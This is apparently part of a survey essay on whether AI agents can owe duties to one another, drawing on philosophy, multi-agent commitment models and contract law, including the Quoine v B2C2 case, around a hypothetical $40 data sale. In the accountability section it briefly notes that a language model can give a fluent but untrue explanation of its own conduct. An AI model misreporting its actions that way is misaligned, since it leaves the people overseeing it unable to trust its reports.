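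Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, ask whether machines can perform speech acts at all. A speech act is something one can do by saying that one is doing it, such as promising or warning. A doorbell communicates that someone is at the door, but it doesn't assert it. Many philosophers think that speech acts require elaborate intentions, including an intention that the listener recognise the speaker's intention. Green and Michel reach a more permissive view in two steps:

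- A speaker needs objectives rather than intentions. A machine has an objective if it represents how the world should be changed, can draw inferences from that representation, and behaves in ways that are best explained by it. It needn't be conscious.
- A proxy who speaks within the limits of someone else's commitments doesn't need the elaborate intentions either. When a tax official writes that a resident still owes $198, she speaks for the State of Missouri.

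They imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks about the circumstances, and decides whether to warn them or fine them up to €20. They think it would make real assertions and give real warnings on the police department's behalf. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible, and they doubt that the argument covers every speech act, since a sincere apology requires regret.

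A promise requires no particular feeling, so the argument seems to apply to B's promise to deliver clean rows as well. But the promise would then belong to B's company, just as the tax demand belongs to Missouri. Keshet's objection that a language model cannot commit itself would also be much weaker, because B wouldn't have to commit itself. Green and Michel say that a machine that receives a promise must at least recognise that someone is making one. A can plausibly do that, but a secretary can also recognise a promise made to her employer, so recognising a promise doesn't show that it was made to A.

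### Duties among robots

*Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* (Ashrafian, 2014) rewords the first article of a 1997 declaration of human responsibilities to cover individuals of any "technological origin". Each would have a primary responsibility to treat humans humanely and, where this doesn't conflict with the first, a secondary one to treat artificially intelligent individuals humanely. Robots would therefore owe each other humane treatment, but would have to put human needs first.

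Ashrafian writes about future machines that are sentient, rational and self-conscious. The paper's main example is a battalion of robots that gives up a strategic position to treat injured children. Such machines might have the well-being that Raz requires, but there is little reason to think A does. Ashrafian also compares robots to the free provincials of the Roman Empire, who had legal protection but fewer rights than citizens. Ashrafian would at first bar robots from independent business. They could then owe one another humane treatment but could not take on debts of their own.

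Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that a robot can have entitlements and duties without being sentient. When Arnold and Anita take a walk and Arnold goes too fast, Anita is entitled to ask him to slow down. Löhr asks readers to imagine first that Anita behaves in exactly the same way but has no inner experience, and then that she is a robot. Criticism and apology would still set the terms on which each will cooperate. Löhr argues that if these words keep their function, people can use them correctly of the robot, and the robot then has the entitlements and duties that the words presuppose.

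This applies only to a robot that can assess whether criticism is justified and refuse to cooperate. In one of Löhr's examples, a household robot remembers that John pushed it and won't make him a sandwich until he apologises. If he pushes it again, an apology is no longer enough.

A could likewise complain about the rows, stop buying, and return only once B had shown that it checks its files. But an error code and an automatic block might coordinate trade between two programs just as well, and nobody would infer an entitlement from an error code. Löhr's argument is more persuasive when one side is a person, because the person already uses words like "owe" and "apologise" to manage the relationship. The rest of the argument also depends on a link between a word's function and its correct use, which Löhr claims only is "not implausible".

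### Passing the duty through to the principals

According to the pass-through view, a duty between agents is just a duty between their principals. In the sale, B's duty belongs only to its company and is owed only to the other agent's principal.

Löhr argues against this reduction. If the robot oversalts the soup, Arnold can ask it for a reason, and it might reply that it will add water later. The company could only refer him to an engineer, who would explain the algorithm, and it would deny that the mistake was its own. But this difference in explanations doesn't show that the robot, rather than the company, owes the duty. A waiter and a restaurant's head office may explain a ruined dinner differently, but the restaurant still owes the refund. Löhr accepts that the owner remains responsible if the robot breaks other people's property.

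Another of Löhr's cases fits the pass-through view better than Löhr suggests. Arnold abandons the robot on a mountain hike, and it demands that he give notice in future. Löhr justifies this demand on the grounds that it helps the two cooperate and keeps a valuable machine from getting lost or damaged. The second reason is the owner's interest.

On the pass-through view, there would be no debt if A's firm also owned B, because nobody has rights against themselves. This seems correct. A company's print shop may bill the marketing department $200, but head office can cancel the bill without wronging anyone.

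The view can also be right about only one side of the sale. Su and Teo, in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, consider the objection that the law could put duties on AI systems without giving them any rights. In the $40 sale, B would owe clean rows to A's firm, and A would hold no right. Someone convinced that B could have a duty of its own could accept this arrangement. The arguments for making A a creditor are weaker, because A's firm already has the interest in clean rows, final control over the claim, and the ability to complain.

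### When both principals are gone

That reasoning depends on there being a firm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and runs for years after its owner dies. Suppose A and B are both like this. Their companies no longer exist, but A still buys a file from B every Tuesday. One Tuesday, B keeps the $40 and sends nothing.

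Often somebody will still own the money. Heirs inherit from a dead owner, and in English law the property of a dissolved company generally passes to the Crown. The pass-through view still works in these cases, even if the new owners have never heard of A or B. Leibo and colleagues also worry about owners hidden behind shell companies or decentralised networks. Those owners are hard to sue, but the duties can pass through to them because they exist.

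If there is no one behind either agent, the pass-through view implies that B owes nothing. The control account might imply that B does owe a duty, because nobody can overrule A any more and A has the final say over whether B must deliver. A could gain this claim through its owner's death without any change in A itself, just as a first mate takes command when the captain dies. It is harder to say whether B has any freedom for A to control.

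Under the interest account, whether A can hold a claim depends on A's purpose. Kurki imagines a property tycoon who sets up a company under an AI's control to promote business in a district, then gives up all control over the company. If Elisabeth contracts to pay this company $5,000, she owes the money to the company and not to the tycoon, because failing to pay would directly set back only the company's goals. If A's firm had set it up to maintain a public archive of rainfall records, that purpose could outlast the firm, and A might hold a claim as the archive's administrator. But if A only bought data for the firm's sales forecasts, its purpose ended with the firm.

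Kurki also argues that if the law went on recognising an AI's contracts after the AI had stopped serving any human project, it would make most legal sense to treat the AI as the creditor, because a contractual duty owed to nobody is hard to understand. But Kurki thinks the law would probably be making a moral error by letting the AI keep that position.

Under Darwall's and Gilbert's accounts, it makes no difference that the companies A and B acted for no longer exist. Authority to demand and joint commitment depend on what A and B can do, so if A and B lacked the necessary capacities while the companies existed, they still lack them.

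Leibo and colleagues would set aside the question of what A really is and ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give it. They point to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. This example is a good reason to make an ownerless agent answer for harm, but it concerns only what the agent owes to others. There can also be practical reasons to let an agent hold claims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), for example, defend basic contract and property rights for AI as a way to protect human safety. If people relied on A's rainfall archive, they would have reason to want suppliers to treat A as a real customer. If nobody relied on either agent, B's failure to deliver on Tuesday would leave an order unfilled but would not let anyone down.

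## Formal models of commitments between agents

Multi-agent systems research is the study of programs that cooperate, compete or trade with one another. Since the 1990s, researchers in this field have written down what one program owes another, without first settling whether a program can owe anything. They did so because when different people build the programs on each side of a deal, both sides need a way to tell whether the deal went as agreed.

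### From hidden intentions to public commitments

In the AI research of the 1970s, a program's commitments were to its own plan. The computer scientist Munindar Singh gives the example of "least-commitment planning" in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, where a program keeps as many options open as possible for as long as possible. Such a program does best with few commitments, since nobody else relies on them.

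When researchers began to connect programs in the 1980s, many tried to define commitments between programs in terms of private states such as beliefs. On this approach, B is committed to delivering a file to A if both believe that B will deliver it, each believes that the other believes this, and so on without end. Singh thinks this is wrong. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her from buying another one, and Alessia realizes this. They don't mutually believe that Bianca will hand over the camera, but Bianca has still made the offer and Alessia could file a complaint. Mutual belief is also fragile, because one doubt at even the hundredth level of beliefs about beliefs would end it. Programs generally can't create it by sending messages that may be delayed or lost, since every confirmation would itself need to be confirmed.

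The first languages for messages between programs had a similar problem. Liu (2026) recounts in *The Civilization Framework* that one early standard, FIPA-ACL, defined 22 kinds of message by the private mental states of the programs involved. Singh objected that no third party could check whether a program was following the standard. If B tells A "the rows are clean", and the message follows the standard only if B believes it, A would have to look inside B to check, which B's company is unlikely to allow.

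The alternative was to define a message by the public commitment it creates. Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in the 1990s that a commitment from one agent to another is a social relationship that can't be reduced to either agent's mental state. Singh illustrates this with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2004) builds a whole message language on such commitments. The language was meant to work among self-interested programs from different makers, whose honesty couldn't be taken for granted.

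*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) presents a design in which software works out an agent's commitments only from the messages the agent has sent and received, so a change in the agent's beliefs does not alter them.

This avoids Keshet's objection that a language model has no intentions of its own and so cannot commit itself, because B's message creates a commitment regardless of what was going on inside B. But it does so by changing what "commitment" means, so a critic can still ask whether a commitment in this sense is a duty.

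### The notation and its operations

Researchers usually write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

which means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. (The C outside the brackets stands for "commitment". The data cleaner in the $40 deal is always "agent C" below.)

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) also includes a "context group", such as a marketplace, whose rules apply to the commitment and which settles disputes about it. It translates Hohfeld's terms into this notation, so that a duty toward someone becomes a commitment to them.

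Seven operations change a commitment, according to Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides:

- **Create** brings the commitment into being. An offer can do this.
- **Detach** happens when the antecedent comes true. The debtor must now perform, with no further conditions.
- **Discharge** happens when the consequent comes true.
- **Cancel** is the debtor's way of backing out.
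- **Release** lets the debtor off. The 1999 paper gives this power to the creditor and the context group, and counts the result as neither success nor failure.
- **Delegate** puts a new debtor in place of the old one, who in Singh's work remains ultimately responsible.
- **Assign** puts a new creditor in place of the old one.

Deadlines distinguish a commitment that expired from one that an agent violated. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, describe a merchant whose price quote creates a commitment to ship an item. The customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the commitment expires. If the customer pays but the item doesn't ship in time, the merchant has violated the commitment.

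### The $40 deal from offer to breach

The dataset sale needs two commitments. B's offer creates the commitment to A:

C(agent B, agent A, A pays $40, B delivers clean rows)

Agent C's offer creates the other:

C(agent C, agent B, B pays $12, C returns clean rows)

Suppose that both have delivery deadlines. The deal then goes as follows.

| Event | B's commitment to A | Agent C's commitment to B |
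|---|---|---|
| B offers the dataset for $40 | conditional | none yet |
| A pays $40 | detached | none yet |
| Agent C offers to clean the data for $12 | detached | conditional |
| B pays $12 | detached | detached |
| Agent C returns corrupted rows, and its deadline passes | detached | violated, toward B |
| B passes the rows on, and its deadline passes | violated, toward A | violated, toward B |

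Agent C has failed B, and B has failed A. B can't answer A's complaint by blaming agent C, because B committed itself to clean rows and not merely to hiring a cleaner. A has no complaint against agent C in this notation, since agent C never committed itself to A. If agent C had taken over B's commitment by delegation, it would be A's debtor, and B would still be ultimately responsible.

Whether B has discharged its commitment depends partly on how the parties word the consequent. Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it *appear* green to the creditor. "B delivers clean rows" is like the first. If B had instead committed itself to deliver rows that pass A's checks, and the corrupted rows passed, B would have discharged its commitment even though A's firm still lost $900.

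Neither formula includes the $900 or a refund. Designers who want a refund have to add it, for instance as C(agent B, agent A, B violates the delivery commitment, B refunds $40). The language King and colleagues use allows this because one commitment can depend on what has happened to another. A commitment to compensate A's firm for its loss would need another formula.

The context group can also create commitments between parties that never dealt with each other. In Singh's example, Andy accidentally damages someone's car in a parking lot. Andy may have promised the owner nothing, but their society may have a convention that people repair what they damage. A marketplace could have a similar convention for data, and agent C would then be committed to compensate A's firm for its loss. Without such a convention, the model cannot represent the duty of care that agent C's company may have toward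 strangers.

A and B also keep separate records, so B's database may show a completed sale while A's shows a breach. King and colleagues study a related problem, in which a creditor expects something that the debtor doesn't know is due. For example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for the merchant, but the merchant doesn't hear about the payment and so doesn't know to ship. The researchers' method identifies which messages the parties must forward to each other to prevent this. In the $40 deal, A would need to tell B about the corrupted rows.

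### Why an agent can commit only itself

Singh holds that an agent becomes a debtor only through its own communications, since otherwise it wouldn't be autonomous. Agent A therefore can't make agent B its debtor by announcing that B owes it a file. Promise theory, a related body of work, starts from the same idea. As Liu summarises it, an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

Requests can be modelled without breaking this rule, even though people make them to get others to do things. In *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols*, Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues (2024) treat a request as creating only a conditional commitment. When A asks B for a file, B must send it if B accepts, but B can decline and owe nothing.

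The rule also applies to what B tells A about agent C. If B writes "agent C will have the rows cleaned by noon", only B is committed. If C refuses the job, B must find another agent to clean them or break its commitment.

Castelfranchi would require the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists. He worries that an agent could otherwise "commit" itself to harming somebody, which is a threat. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is binding from the moment the merchant makes it, even if the customer says nothing until paying a week later. A creditor who doesn't want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. Singh seems to be right about ordinary sales, where an offer does bind the seller, but his view would also make the victim of a threat a creditor, which is odd.

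Singh also lets debtors cancel commitments at will, but the context group can attach consequences to cancellation. For example, a marketplace may accept a merchant's cancellation if a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, but it may ban the merchant or pursue fraud charges if the merchant cancels because the price has gone up.

However, the rule protects an agent's autonomy only to the extent that the agent can make its own choices. In the 1999 paper, an agent that takes on a role in a group also takes on the commitments that come with the role. Singh remarks that people in a caste-based society can't choose their roles, and that most applied multi-agent systems of the time were similar. If B's engineers register B as a "verified seller", B acquires the commitments of a verified seller, although the engineers made the choice.

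### Smart contracts and Ricardian contracts

A commitment in Singh's sense describes what an agent should do, but the agent can still do something else. A smart contract, by contrast, is a program that automatically carries out the terms of a deal when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, so neither side can stop it alone. Nick Szabo, who introduced the idea in the 1990s, saw the vending machine as a primitive ancestor of the smart contract.

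A and B could use one for the dataset. A locks $40 in the program, which pays B as soon as B uploads a file with 10,000 rows in the agreed format. This prevents A from keeping the file without paying and B from taking the money without uploading anything. But the program checks only what it was programmed to check, in this case the number of rows and the format, so B would still get the $40 if agent C's error had swapped customers' postcodes.

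Ian Grigg's Ricardian contract, also from the 1990s, ties a payment to the words that explain it. It is a signed legal document that both people and software can read. Each transaction includes a hash, a short code computed from the document's text that changes if anyone alters a word. In the postcode case, the contract would show which company made the promise and whether "clean" meant accurate or only well formatted. A Ricardian contract doesn't have to execute anything, but designers can link its text to code that performs it.

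Smart contracts raise the question of whether a program that can't breach has a duty at all. Singh uses "regimentation" for designs that prevent bad behaviour, as opposed to rules that agents can be held accountable for breaking. Singh thinks an engineer who can force every program to behave correctly doesn't need to model commitments.

A duty to pay can remain even when payment is automatic. A tenant who sets up a standing order still owes the rent, and if the bank's system fails, the landlord will ask the tenant for it. Similarly, A's firm has the duty to pay for the data because it agreed to do so, and the smart contract is how it pays. It is hard to see what duty the smart contract itself could have, because it makes no decisions.

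An unbreakable commitment also differs from an irrevocable one. Singh allows for commitments that the debtor has no power to cancel, but the debtor can still fail to perform them. B's commitment to deliver clean rows could be irrevocable, and B could still send bad data even with the $40 locked in a smart contract.

As with the order to ship corrupt rows, it matters whether B holds a file back for the customer's sake or because a filter blocks it, even though the two versions of B might have the same delivery record.

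### Agents that hold each other to account

The notation can show that B violated its commitment, but not why, or what B should do differently next time. Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that accountability requires more than reasoning about norms and commitments. They observe that most work treats AI systems as things for people to hold to account, and ask what it would take for an agent to give accounts of its conduct to other agents and demand accounts from them.

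They borrow three phases from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. The $40 deal could go through them like this:

1. **Information.** A asks B what happened. B reports that it hired agent C for $12, received the file at 10:40 and forwarded it a minute later.
2. **Debate.** A asks why B didn't check the file. B answers that it has a rule to skip checks on jobs under $20. A asks whether a check would have caught the error, and B runs one and finds that it would have.
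3. **Judgment.** A decides whether B's conduct was acceptable and what should follow.

A judgment can lead to remedies other than punishment. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds: correcting the service, compensating the injured party, penalising those responsible, and preventing the failure from happening again. A might ask for a correct file, some part of the $900, or a change to the $20 rule. B could then call agent C to account in the same way.

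Their example is a fictional earthquake relief mission. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are in worse condition. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot explains that it may do so only if its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, which postpones the drones' maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that nobody consulted a maintenance technician.

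This example shows how an account can improve a system and how a hasty remedy can damage it. But in the example, people demand the accounts, and the operator can rewrite every robot's rules, whereas A can't rewrite B's. A could stop buying from B or complain to the marketplace, but B might not care. Cranefield and Oren themselves say that an accountability relationship implies power over the party that gives the account.

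Cranefield and Oren propose a research agenda and haven't built such agents. Several of the problems they raise would come up in the $40 deal. B has to decide which records to keep before it knows what A will ask. A has to decide whether an inquiry is worth its cost, which it might be over $900 but probably not over a typing error. A also needs a standard for judging B's performance. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible. Likewise, B shouldn't have to answer for data that met the agreed standard just because cleaner data was available.

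They suggest that language models could help with the debate and the remedies, but warn about hallucination. This is a serious worry in the information phase because a language model can write a fluent explanation of why it skipped a check whether or not the explanation is true. A would therefore want B's logs as well as its explanation.

### Contracts between independently accountable parties

Parties often change deals after making them. If agent C is running late, B may ask A for another day, and A and B may then understand the new terms differently. In *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe software they designed for this problem. They build on an earlier distinction between delegation contracts, which authorise someone to act for one principal, and collaboration contracts, which hold among independently accountable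 parties.

Each of their commitments has the usual debtor, creditor, antecedent and consequent, plus an identifier, a deadline, a source of authority, a list of required evidence and a remedy. The whole contract has numbered versions that nobody can overwrite.

In the paper's main example, a buyer wants 100 units and has a budget of 1,000, but the supplier can provide only 90, at 10 each. The agents of the buyer, the supplier and a transport company exchange proposals. Commitments begin only when every company whose consent is required has confirmed exactly the same text, so an agent that writes "accept" in the conversation hasn't yet bound anyone. This rule is stricter than Singh's model, in which an offer already commits the agent that makes it.

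Then a road closes, and the transport agent proposes a later delivery date. The buyer's commitment to pay isn't due yet, because the goods haven't arrived, and a proposal about dates could easily leave it out. The software therefore takes the list of outstanding commitments from its own ledger and ignores the list in the proposal. The new version must say what happens to each one:

- **Carry** continues it unchanged.
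- **Discharge** ends it because the debtor has performed.
- **Excuse** ends it under an agreed exception.
- **Breach** records a violation.
- **Waive** releases the debtor, with the consent of someone entitled to give it.

The old version stays in force until the companies confirm the new one, and silence doesn't count as consent. If B asked for an extra day and A's firm never replied, the original deadline would stand.

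Wang and colleagues tested this check on deliberately difficult cases. The software reached the correct outcome in 74% of them with the check and 32% without it. The difference is large, but the cases were chosen to target this weakness. Another of their comparisons showed the opposite result, and they couldn't establish why.

Their design also makes the companies, rather than their agents, the parties and debtors, so replacing an agent within a company changes nothing in the agreement. If B's company switched to a newer agent after A had paid, the company would still owe the rows and the old B would owe nothing. Liu states more generally that because agents come and go, responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation and with a record that outlasts the agents.

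### The objection that this is only bookkeeping

A critic could accept these formal models and still say that they merely keep track of open orders, since "C(agent B, agent A, …)" is a line in a database that an engineer can delete.

But on Singh's account, deleting the line wouldn't end the commitment. If a professor mails a student an offer of a research assistantship, the professor is committed from then on, even before the student knows about it. If the letter gets lost, the professor can escape the commitment only because nobody else knows of it, and anyone who finds the letter can prove that the commitment existed. B's order record is similar evidence. An engineer who deletes it hasn't released B, because only the creditor or the context group can do that.

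A record of a debt can sometimes be the debt itself. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) uses a kind of rule made famous by the philosopher John Searle, "A counts as B in context C". A piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. By the same kind of rule, a number in a bank's computer counts as a debt to a customer, so the customer's savings are, in a sense, only an entry in a database.

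These rules work only because a group of people accepts them, so it matters which group backs B's commitment. A Monopoly player who lands on someone else's hotel owes rent under the rules of the game, but no court will make her pay it. If nothing backs B's commitment except the protocol that A and B both run, B owes A the rows in roughly the same way. A marketplace that can expel B, or a court that can order B's company to pay, would give the commitment force outside the protocol. But people run marketplaces and courts, and they may well decide that the debtor is the company, not B.

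The critic's point about morality is stronger. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) describes a practical commitment as being obliged to another to bring something about. But the later retrospective says that obligations carry a moral connotation that commitments lack. Singh leaves this connotation out deliberately, so that if a friend promises a ride to the airport and doesn't show up, we can say the friend broke a commitment before asking whether the friend forgot or had an emergency.

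That makes the formal model useful for testing language models, since an experimenter can count kept and broken commitments, or see whether penalties change the count, without having to judge intent. But the count leaves out much of what people care about when someone lets them down. An airline that overbooked on purpose and one that lost a plane to a lightning strike could have the same list of violated commitments.

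## Contract law when programs deal with each other

When programs make a contract with each other, present law places the duties on the people or firms that used them. Lawyers call the rule that treats a program's act as the act of a person or firm "attribution". *Contracting by Agent*, an article from the American law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that a court can therefore find that a purchase binds a human principal without first deciding whether the software has consciousness or intent.

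Attribution works well enough for an ordinary sale. It gets harder when a dispute depends on what somebody knew, expected or permitted, because nobody was watching when the programs made the deal.

### The American rules on electronic agents

Two American statutes address the concern that a contract needs people who agree to it. One is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that 49 states have adopted. It defines an "electronic agent", a name that doesn't make the software a legal agent, as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without an individual's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that this definition is broad enough to cover both old stock-ordering software and new shopping agents.

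Under Section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract for the parties that use them, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms.

The other statute is the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under it, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped make it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Congress didn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to look to other law. If a thief took over agent A's wallet and bought the dataset, a court would need that other law to decide whether A's firm had to pay.

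Section 10(2) of UETA also lets a customer undo a transaction made in error if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. A company can't remove this protection through its terms of service. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, cite the rule in discussing a hypothetical shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.

By its wording, section 10(2) covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 at an automated checkout. Stern and Greenwood and the Future of Privacy Forum both apply it more broadly, to mistakes that a customer's own shopping agent makes. It's doubtful that the section helps someone whose own software made the error, and a company isn't an individual. If agent A bought 100 copies of the dataset by accident, A's firm would probably need another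 argument.

Companies can use a different part of section 10. Suppose the firms running A and B had agreed that the programs would repeat every order back before confirming it, and B skipped that step. If A's order for one copy arrived as an order for ten, and repeating it would have caught the error, A's firm might be able to reject the extra nine.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, drafts model statutes for countries to adopt. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers machine-to-machine transactions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The text and official guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published contain these main rules:

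- **Article 5.** A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it.
- **Article 6.** The terms of a contract may take the form of computer code.
- **Article 7.** The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a program's actions. Without one, the action belongs to the person who used the program for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
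- **Article 8.** In some cases, a party can't rely on an action that the other side didn't expect. Countries can leave this article out.
- **Article 10.** Using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from the consequences of breaking the law. The guide extends this to breaking a contract.

The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in Article 5 because it might imply that a program has a will. Under this approach, agent B has no legal duties, and B's company has whatever duties the sale creates.

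It can be hard to tell who "used" a program. If A runs on a cloud company's servers, with a model from a second company and settings chosen by A's firm, all three had some part in the purchase. Under the guide, a court would look for the party with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That would normally be A's firm. The firm might still have a claim against the cloud company if the service was faulty, but the Model Law doesn't cover that dispute.

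Under Article 8, a business bears the risk of what its software does, unless the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it. Suppose a fault makes B offer its $40 dataset for 40 cents. If similar datasets never sell for less than $30, A's firm probably can't hold B's company to the offer. If the fault had produced a price of $36, A's firm would have no reason to suspect a fault, and B's company would have to honour the offer.

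The article covers programming errors, outside interference and unexpected results from a system that is working as designed. Some of the people who prepared the Model Law thought the article was unnecessary because countries already have rules about mistake, and worried that it could disturb those rules, so UNCITRAL made it optional. The parties can also agree to a different rule, and the European Law Institute has drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts.

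There is little sign so far that countries have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September 2026 has columns for eleven model laws, the latest from 2022, but none for this one, which suggests but doesn't prove that UNCITRAL had recorded no enactments. In May, the Government Gazette of Mauritius (2026) published an Act that recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". The term appears in a 2005 UN convention, so Mauritius may have been following that older text. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a Commonwealth model law meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

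### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's courts have dealt with a contract made by programs on both sides. Quoine ran a digital currency exchange, and one of its own programs kept the market supplied by posting offers based on prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords for security but overlooked this program, which lost its price data and stopped posting offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another digital currency.

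The rest happened automatically on 19 April:

1. With few offers left, Quoine's platform calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their loans.
2. The platform closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2, an electronic trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on other offers on the platform. When it found too few, it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

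B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. But Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, since its customers would never knowingly have paid that price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The case therefore depended on what B2C2 knew, although nobody there had been watching the trades. According to *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine argued that the program was more than a tool, so its knowledge could count as its user's.

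The trial judge, Simon Thorley, rejected this argument in 2019 and ruled against Quoine. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and they did only what they were programmed to do. He therefore asked what the programmer had known. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders, had chosen the 10-bitcoin price to protect the firm when market data ran short. The judge found that Boonen hadn't believed anyone trading at that price would be doing so by mistake.

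Quoine appealed, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on contract by four judges to one. (It reversed a separate finding that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.) The majority agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, but included anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. It also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

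Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it made little sense to ask what a programmer was thinking long before a trade that no person would see. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances. Anyone who saw ether selling at 250 times its market price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand.

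The majority's rule gives traders certainty, because a seller can spend the money without worrying that a court will later call the price absurd. But the rule also rewards B2C2 for having nobody watching the trades. A human trader at the keyboard that day would have seen the error, and B2C2 could then have lost the case.

### Programs that learn

Thorley deliberately confined his reasoning to deterministic programs, and that reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Boonen chose the number 10, but it may be that nobody at B's company chose $40, because B could have set the price after reading a dozen competing listings. The people who trained the model work elsewhere and have never heard of the dataset. A court looking for a programmer who knew about a mistake would find either a developer who knew nothing about the sale or a company that had only told B to sell data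 at a good price.

Suppose B accidentally offers its dataset for 40 cents, and A writes in its log, "This price is probably an error. Buy before they fix it." If a human buyer had written that, the law would ordinarily treat her employer as knowing about the mistake. Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the sale might stand because nobody at A's firm knew. A firm could then profit from other people's errors by letting its software look for them and never reading the logs.

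Treating A's records as the firm's knowledge would fix this without implying that A has a mind. A firm already can't deny knowing about a letter just because its clerk filed it without telling anyone. Deciding which records count is difficult, though. A language model may produce thousands of words of working notes about a single purchase, some of them wrong or contradictory, and a lawyer could find a suspicious sentence in almost any log.

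UNCITRAL considered writing a rule about state of mind but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to infer state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put the system into operation. Article 8 avoids part of the problem because its test also covers what the other party *should* have known, much as Mance's did. A's firm would lose the 40-cent bargain if a sensible data buyer would have spotted the error, whatever the log contained.

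### Why software is not a legal agent

Many lawyers would rather start from agency law, the rules for one person acting on behalf of another. In the United States, the standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. It describes a relationship in which a principal agrees that someone will act on its behalf and under its control, and that other person agrees to do so. A legal agent can bind the principal in several ways. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply these same categories to AI:

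- **Actual authority** comes from what the principal has told the legal agent. It includes implied authority to do what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants.
- **Apparent authority** comes from what the principal has led an outsider to believe. A company that puts a salesman behind its counter can't easily tell a customer that he had no power to sell.
- **Ratification** happens when a principal knowingly accepts the benefit of something that nobody had authorised.

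Software doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent, because a program isn't a person in law and can't consent to act for someone. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human employee acting as a company's agent, by contrast, owes the company loyalty and care, and may have to compensate an outsider for claiming authority they didn't have.

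Whether the law treats a program as a tool or like a human agent can change who wins a case. Suppose A's settings limit its spending on data to $30, but it pays B $40. If A were a human buyer, her firm would be bound if it had led B's company to think she could spend that much, perhaps by registering her on a marketplace with no stated limit. Otherwise the firm could refuse the purchase, and B's company could sue the buyer herself. If A is a tool, the purchase is the firm's own act under Article 7, and the private $30 limit makes no difference unless B's company knew or should have known about it. Treating A as a tool therefore leaves B's company with no buyer to sue, but gives the firm fewer grounds for refusing the purchase.

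Apparent authority raises the same problem as mistake. It requires an outsider who reasonably believes that the legal agent has authority, but in a deal between A and B, the only outsider monitoring the deal is B, a program. A court could ask what B's company would have believed if a person there had reviewed the deal. It could also rely on a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised, if A presented one.

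### Using agency law by analogy

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to software, but recommends that engineers use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Lawyers have spent centuries working out how an assistant can go wrong with vague instructions, and computer scientists now face much the same problem.

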